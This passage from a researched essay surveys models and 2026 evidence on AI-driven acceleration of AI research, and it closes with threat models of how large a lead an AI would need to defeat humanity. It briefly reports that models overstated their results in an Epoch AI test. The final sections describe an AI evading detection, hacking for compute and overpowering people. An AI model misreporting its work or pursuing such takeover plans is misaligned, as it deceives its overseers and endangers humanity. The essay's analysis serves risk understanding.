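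time for the next doubling = 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) × time for the last one.

Here *p* is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. Their median for it is 0.3, the product of two discounts: 0.6 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and 0.5 because they credit half of software progress to thinking and half to the computing power used for experiments, which stays fixed. Doubling the researchers therefore multiplies the pace by only 1.23. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but progress speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it.

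| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, *p* = 1 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month, *p* = 1 | 25 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, *p* = 0.3 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month, *p* = 0.3 | 13 months | 10 months | 9 months |

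Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. With *p* at 0.3, an "explosion" reaches that gain only about four months sooner than a "fizzle". So for the first thousandfold gain, which may be all that matters to the people watching, the initial pace is more important than whether *r* is above or below 1.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation on the day an AI developer fully automates its research. They define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then hold the number of chips constant and assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or get legal advice.

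Besides *p*, the simulation needs three inputs. The first is the initial speed-up, the factor by which automation accelerates software progress on the first day. The simulation draws it from between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The second is *r*, drawn from between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is the distance to the limits of software, which exist because even the best algorithm needs some minimum computing power to reach expert performance. The simulation places these limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year. As software approaches these limits, *r* falls steadily to zero.

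They conclude that the loop has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with gains from both chips and software, although only software improves in the simulation. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works or far more room for improvement than they expect.

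The previous section worked out the value of a lead at two faster paces, three years of progress in one year and ten years in one. Davidson and Houlden also cite a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress might produce a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level AIs would end up with 30 million superhuman ones.

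Most of the 60% comes from the initial speed-up. A factor of 8 in software means four times the recent overall pace, because software has supplied about half of progress. Three years of progress would then take nine months even if the loop never accelerated. With every input at its median, the pseudocode gives about seven and a half months. The pace peaks only about 30% above its starting level, because *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Fitting ten years of progress into one, however, requires either a very large initial speed-up or an *r* that stays favourable for a long time.

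This is a problem because the initial speed-up is among the least certain inputs. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much such automation would accelerate overall progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Other methods gave between 5 and 417 times for software, though the highest figure is for a more capable system than the one in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden chose a range towards the low end, partly because weaker AI will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

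Their value for *r* is better supported, but it still relies on a good deal of judgement. They begin with 1.4, which Epoch AI estimated from image-recognition software. They double it because better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper, and raise it again, to 4, to include improvements made after the main training. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can't make the easy gains that come with new hardware scales, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. The final estimate is close to the first, but a slightly different judgement at any step would bring it below 1. As a check, they ignore gains in intelligence and count only how much cheaper the same AI becomes to run, which gives an *r* of roughly 1 to 2.

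They say that their estimate of the distance to the limits is mostly guesswork. A person uses perhaps 10^24 computing operations to learn everything they know by adulthood, and they suppose that the first fully automated AI researcher needs about 10^28, so machines would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. They base the rest of the distance on reasons to think that people are far from optimal learners. A human life is short, people spend little of it on relevant study, and evolution had to fit the brain into a skull.

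### Better taste instead of more researchers

Davidson and Houlden convert every gain in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the reasoning behind such models implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

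The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, avoids this by modelling the quality of research directly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and no longer needs human colleagues. In the third, AI improves itself until it either becomes superintelligent or stalls for lack of chips. To count as superintelligent, an AI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

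Taste matters after the first stage because, once coding takes almost no effort, a project has more experiments ready than chips to run them on. Coding even faster then hardly helps, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

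In the median case there is no such singularity. If only taste were improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. But doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as steeply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, the project's earlier and more aggressive scenario.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. His own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI. These intervals start earlier, before AI matches people at everything, so takeoff by his definition would be shorter.

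Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than the values of particular parameters. When the model came out, he expected little evidence either way within a year.

### How short can a lap of the loop be?

A better algorithm has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, and the 2025 version of the AI Futures Model left out the time this takes. A 2026 revision by the AI Futures Project simulates the leading developer's training runs, which made the model's takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. One of the forecasters gave a 25% chance that steps missing from the model would stretch any takeoff to at least six months. The revision also contained some evidence for faster takeoffs, since early results from a test of research taste led Lifland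 to expect AI's taste to improve faster than he had thought.

Davidson and Houlden had also tried adding retraining, and it barely changed their results. In their variant, whenever the pace of progress doubles, the AI researchers use one doubling of software efficiency to make training runs half as long. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of software efficiency, it now doubles after every six. This slowdown is small, but the variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter as fast as progress speeds up.

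*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows how much depends on this assumption. In the simple formula with *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first. Growth can reach such a vertical asymptote only if the *generation time*, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes a fixed minimum time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves. Ord also identifies a class of growth that the standard economic equations leave out, which is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

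Real training runs and experiments take time, so the generation time can't keep shrinking forever. This rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, each one takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and none can take less than a quarter of a month. The loop hits that floor after 12 doublings and about seven months. Over the remaining five months of the year, at a steady rate, it completes about 20 more, a further gain of a million times. A defender who needs six months to respond would be in much the same position as if there were no floor. With the milder value of *p*, the floor would matter much later, if at all.

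### A model with no explosion in it

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some of them can greatly change its forecasts. One, which sets whether longer tasks become progressively easier for AI to master, can by itself move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent about 15 hours building a version with eight parameters to see which results still held.

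METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* makes deliberately conservative assumptions. In its model, AI approaches but never reaches full automation of AI research, and the work left to humans always limits the pace. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, human researchers can concentrate on the remainder and get through it 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 2 times as fast at 50% automation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The model doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, and growth can't become faster than exponential unless the inputs also grow faster than exponentially.

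Even so, the median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, in most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high and AI is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient.

Unlike the other model, Kwa's forecasts when AI will do nearly all the research. He doesn't offer it as a forecast of takeoff, which he thinks could be faster if superhuman taste arrives. It bears on the gap only indirectly. Research can become hundreds of times more productive over several years without a self-sustaining explosion, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing and automation keeps spreading. A model needs either full automation or something like superhuman taste to produce the same gains within several months, which would give much less warning.

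Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. His simpler model roughly agrees with the larger one, but this is weak evidence for both because they share some of these guesses.

### Will a shortage of chips stop the loop?

The most serious objection to this is that AI research requires experiments as well as thinking. A million brilliant researchers would discover little without chips to test their ideas on.

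Economists express the issue as an *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power. Above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one sets a cap on what the other can achieve. If labour and chips count equally to begin with, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 900 times the labour and the same chips |
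|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2.58 | about 300 times |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1. After they allow for duplicated work, the 30 becomes a speed-up of about 15. At an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double the research effort, so the explosion would never start.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 observations of wages, headcounts, chip prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the firms' mix of chips and people changed as chips became cheaper relative to people. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then accounted for the growth of frontier models, which means that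 experiments at realistic scale need ever more computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

So the same dataset yields one estimate that allows an explosion and another that rules it out. The pessimistic estimate has a weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research computing. They took a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, one part research to three parts training, and applied it to every firm in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, but that number is one of the two quantities whose relationship they were trying to estimate.

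Eth and Davidson reply to the objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more of them. Whitfill and Wu respond in their second version that the same algorithms also increase the frontier model's effective size, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Both can be right, depending on what the developer does with the gains. If it puts every improvement into a more powerful model, it gets no extra experiments at that model's scale. If it holds the scale steady for a while, it can run many more, but capability rises more slowly.

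Davidson and Houlden offer another reply. If only frontier-scale experiments matter, their number hasn't grown much in recent years, yet software still improved quickly. Historical estimates of *r* would therefore already reflect the shortage. This is a fair point about the past, but it doesn't show that the same small number of experiments could keep 900 times as many researchers usefully busy.

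*AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of the computing power, and they said about 40%. If they are right, chips are much less of a constraint than Davidson and Houlden assume, since their equal weighting implies a slowdown of nearly 70%. But the researchers were imagining a cut they could adapt to, and none of them has worked in a laboratory with hundreds of times more colleagues than it can supply with chips. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in algorithms.

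Better research taste is probably the most convincing way around the bottleneck, because it makes each experiment more valuable. But even perfectly chosen experiments have to be run, and that may limit progress much sooner in fields outside computing, where experiments involve cells or factories.

### Which numbers has anyone measured?

| Input | Value or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research staff | about 2.4-fold a year | headcounts at AI companies |
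| Growth of software efficiency | 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year | benchmark measurements that disagree widely |
| *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | measurements in a few fields, then several adjustments by judgement |
| Elasticity between labour and chips | about 0 or 2.6 | 27 observations with contradictory results |
| Improvement of AI's research taste | varies by forecaster | AI's past progress through the human range on other measures |
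| Initial speed-up from full automation | 2 to 32 times | small surveys, simple models and judgement |
| Discount for duplicated work | 0.6 | assumption |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | mostly guesswork |

Historical data can improve the top rows, and Tadepalli has made the most careful attempt to use that data. Tadepalli's model replaces the single *r* with two, because AI can contribute to research by doing more kinds of task or by doing the same tasks with less computing power. Neither is enough alone, because if AI becomes very efficient but some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the pace of research. If AI learns every task without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread over more work.

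Each kind of progress therefore needs returns above 1. For the range of tasks, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45, derived from the lengthening of the tasks that AI can complete. For efficiency it is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has been growing about 2.4-fold, and the efficiency estimate is the ratio of those two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because the input ranges are only meant to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the experiments, so a shortage of chips for running them could still prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

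Earlier estimates of the same quantity are below 1 for computer chess (0.83) and above 1 for image recognition (around 1.2) and language models (1.89). The language model estimate is the most relevant to current AI, but it has a wide range, from 1.07 to 3.21. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in Tadepalli's model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. No simulations explode when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and 85% do when it is in the fastest fifth.

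AI companies could supply much of this data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also correct Good's inference that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. Full automation doesn't guarantee one, since ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Research can also accelerate while people are still involved, if AI's contribution is large enough.

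They calculate that the acceleration sustains itself once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. This test doesn't depend on guessing what a fully automated laboratory would be like.

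## How fast is the gap opening in 2026?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did in the preceding year and a half. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data for the assessment, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

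### Eleven weeks inside one company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of staff numbers, AI use, training compute and benchmark scores, including the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

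The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR estimates a factor of about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

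The result depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise never changed. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

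METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

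The earlier level was already high. Epoch AI finds that several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, and most of METR's comparison period falls after that. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the same change in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. There is no sign of a slowdown so far, at least at Anthropic.

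Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted material makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the withheld evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. If so, it is withholding the kind of knowledge a leader has to keep secret to stay ahead.

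### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute.

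Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

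When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the observed pace had already crossed the threshold.

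The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but the delay before outsiders found out does. They learned on 5 November that models from mid-July, about 16 weeks earlier, might have crossed the threshold. If an ordinary year of progress multiplies effective compute by ten, AI advancing at twice that pace multiplies it by about four in 16 weeks.

### What a doubled pace does to the gap

If METR's factor of two applies to effective compute as well as benchmark scores, an institution that takes six months to act will face AI with about 10 times the effective compute of the system that first alarmed it, rather than 3 times. If it takes a year, the AI will have about 100 times as much, rather than 10.

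The gap between the leading companies is not visibly widening. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on its index, up from the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals about four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, so Anthropic's public lead lasted about a week. The two companies' unreleased models may be further apart, but nobody outside the companies has compared them.

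Anthropic's speed-up may not widen its lead over OpenAI, which also relies on its own models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. So far, then, the acceleration is mainly opening a gap between AI and the institutions that might have to respond to it.

### How much faster do the researchers work?

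AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate the speedup required.

If training compute and better algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

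Like Davidson and Houlden, Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight in the search for better algorithms, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast to double or triple that pace.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is a speed-up of roughly ten times, which she calls very uncertain. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more useful than giving each researcher a team of ten.

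Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits the estimate surprisingly well, but self-reports are weak support for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately, because people who work faster may spend the time saved on tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

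A calculation based on code gives a lower number. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model puts the increase in their total output at 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. METR (2026) published this analysis in July, and the speed-up is above 2 in every model it considers. The analysis assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. A LessWrong commenter describes an alternative in which teams can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

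Running Kwa's 2.83 forward through Cotra's steps gives algorithms improving 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of the range METR considers plausible. The difference may be due to AI speeding up much other work besides coding, which Kwa leaves out, or to further improvement since the spring. AI may also have contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

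Randomised trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, would settle some of this, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do seem to speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025. However, developers who expected a lot of help from AI were increasingly staying out of the trial or holding back the tasks AI would help with most, so METR regards its estimate of the speedup as a probable lower bound.

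### Why coding runs ahead of judgement

Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Automation of research as a whole has been slower. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level human supervision rose steeply, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but the company still puts the share that AI does with full autonomy at zero.

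Tests of AI agents working alone suggest that they struggle less with engineering than with other parts of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two AI research questions that human authors had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them. The team saw the same kinds of failure when it repeated the test with another model and different agent software. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), members of CRUX, the Princeton project behind the study, recorded their predictions before the runs, which limits hindsight bias. Still, two questions are a very small sample, and people may be strict judges of someone else's answer to their own question.

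In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

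Prime Intellect, an AI company, also tested agents on AI research, without internet access so that they couldn't borrow ideas. Better models chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results more accurately, so judgement seems to be improving from one model to the next. But no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Coding is ahead most likely because code is easy to check. A program passes or fails its tests, often within seconds, so developers can train a model on a huge number of attempts, and an agent can find and fix its own mistakes during a long task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that the public models of March 2026 could complete suitable software engineering tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, with a 50% success rate. At a 90% success rate, the tasks would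 have to be much shorter.

Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take weeks of experiments on many chips, and even then the result may be ambiguous. Developers therefore have far fewer examples to train models on, and an agent that starts with a poor idea can do a lot of competent engineering before anyone discovers the mistake.

Research can therefore speed up a great deal before AI has good judgement, as long as people still supply it. A good researcher with much more engineering capacity can try many more ideas. METR measured the progress of a company in which people and AI work together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues measured AI working alone. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but those few may matter far more than the rest.

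The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan thinks charts of delegated work are misleading, because handing tasks to AI doesn't automate the whole research process, and even an automated process doesn't guarantee faster progress. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they deliver software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects AI to take over the tasks people can specify, while people remain a bottleneck because they do the hard-to-specify work in between.

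METR's result answers part of this objection. METR measured how fast the models improved, rather than how much work staff delegated, and found that improvement had sped up. But the tasks were well specified, and Narayanan would also expect AI to do well on those, so his argument about the work in between is still open.

### How expert opinion has moved

In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities about automated AI research. Twenty called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mostly agreed that agents would develop from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for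 their own use. Participants in a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios are. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless treats automated research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

Many forecasts made since then have turned out too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, whose estimates Davidson and Houlden use, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The AI Futures Project, checking events against its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that they are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which is close for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Mowshowitz thinks METR's doubling is several months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments can be right, since research at one company may run ahead of events as a whole.

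In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. He writes in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that he came to this view reluctantly, based on public information.

Clark also co-wrote a paper that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 28 September 2026. His 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, all writing in a personal capacity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. Preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to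 automate. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that, by mid-2028, AI will carry out research projects that take people months.

The Chinese journalist 梦瑶 (2026) reports in *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文* that, in the paper's extreme case, a year of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks, which is roughly ten years of progress in one. The paper warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. It calls for governments to place auditors inside AI companies and develop ways to limit the speed of progress. Much of its evidence about automation comes from the companies' own reports, so the prominence of its authors shows how seriously insiders take the possibility but doesn't add an independent measurement.

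Christiano's statement of September 2026 is more surprising, because he had long expected a gradual takeoff. He published it when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he will serve on the safety committee. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranges from several months to several years. He wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

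Making about nine years of algorithmic progress in six months would require about 18 times the average pace of those years. If algorithms have accounted for half of all progress, this would equal about four or five years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives about a 40% chance of more than three years' progress within four months, so Christiano's scenario is well within that model's range.

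It is also compatible with a gradual approach to full automation, which is much of what Christiano had predicted. But if automation came within 18 months and world output then doubled in one year, there would have been no time for the earlier four-year doubling that his 2018 definition of a slow takeoff requires.

Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He is most concerned about a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which he thinks could kill most people, but the percentages are not estimates of human extinction. They imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong before then. He describes the numbers as his subjective beliefs, without a precise or stable model behind them.

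### What the data can say about full automation

The 2026 measurements show that AI can speed up its own development considerably while people still choose most of the important directions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Unusual things could therefore happen while AI development still needs human researchers.

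But the measurements come from a period when companies still had human judgement and were adding chips. In the scenarios Davidson and Houlden simulate, AI supplies all the judgement and the number of chips stays fixed. If AI's judgement is poor, millions of added automated researchers could waste scarce experiments. If it becomes as good as the best researchers', the pace could rise well beyond anything METR observed. Today's factor of two doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely.

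METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't show whether the acceleration is compounding, because it only compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average before. A single step up to a faster but constant pace could produce that number, and so could a pace that was still rising in October 2026. Cotra warns that if the acceleration is compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR (2026), on the economics of recursive self-improvement, lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, or AI skills that help with algorithms but not with other work. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain relationship is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. The published figures also leave out the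 shortest possible time for one cycle of the feedback loop, which Ord identifies as pivotal.

Even after full automation, more data of the same quality might not show whether the loop will sustain itself or fizzle out. With Davidson and Houlden's median discount for extra researchers, a loop that will sustain itself (*r* = 1.2) and one that will fizzle out (*r* = 0.8) differ in pace by a factor of only about 1.5 after five doublings of software efficiency. METR's 95% interval is wider than that, spanning a factor of almost 1.9.

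## How large a lead over humanity would be enough?

Nobody knows how large a capability gap an AI would need to defeat humanity, and the main proposals measure the gap differently. Some consider how much better the AI plans, others how many copies of it are running, and others how long people would need to stop it. History and nuclear strategy suggest that a modest lead can be enough if the opponents are divided, but that even an enormous lead can fail if they can retaliate.

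### Plans that nobody can foresee

The classic threshold is Bostrom's set of cognitive superpowers, which concerns the quality of the AI's thinking. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explains that an AI with all of these superpowers could develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build but strong enough to overpower human armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. Each ability can help the AI gain others, since an AI that can hack can take computing power for research, and one that earns money can pay people to build things. It might therefore need only one or two to begin with.

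People can't expect to foresee how a far more capable AI could defeat them. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves, because anyone who could predict the moves could play as well as the grandmaster. If the gap in ability is that wide, a person's failure to think of a way the AI could win is weak evidence that it couldn't.

*The Problem* (2024) gives reasons to expect a gap this wide. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to act aggressively to prevent a catastrophe. The paper says that within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than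 neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain, but a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

Go is a favourable example of AI overtaking humans. Chess programs first beat a human tournament player in 1967 and took another 30 years to beat the world champion. Go also has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. An AI that meant to overthrow humanity could never rehearse the whole attempt.

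Go players measure a gap in skill by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. With enough extra stones, the weaker player can beat even the strongest opponent. In a conflict with AI, people would start with the armies, power stations and chip factories. MIRI makes a good case that AI will far exceed human skill, but nobody has worked out how large a starting advantage that skill could overcome.

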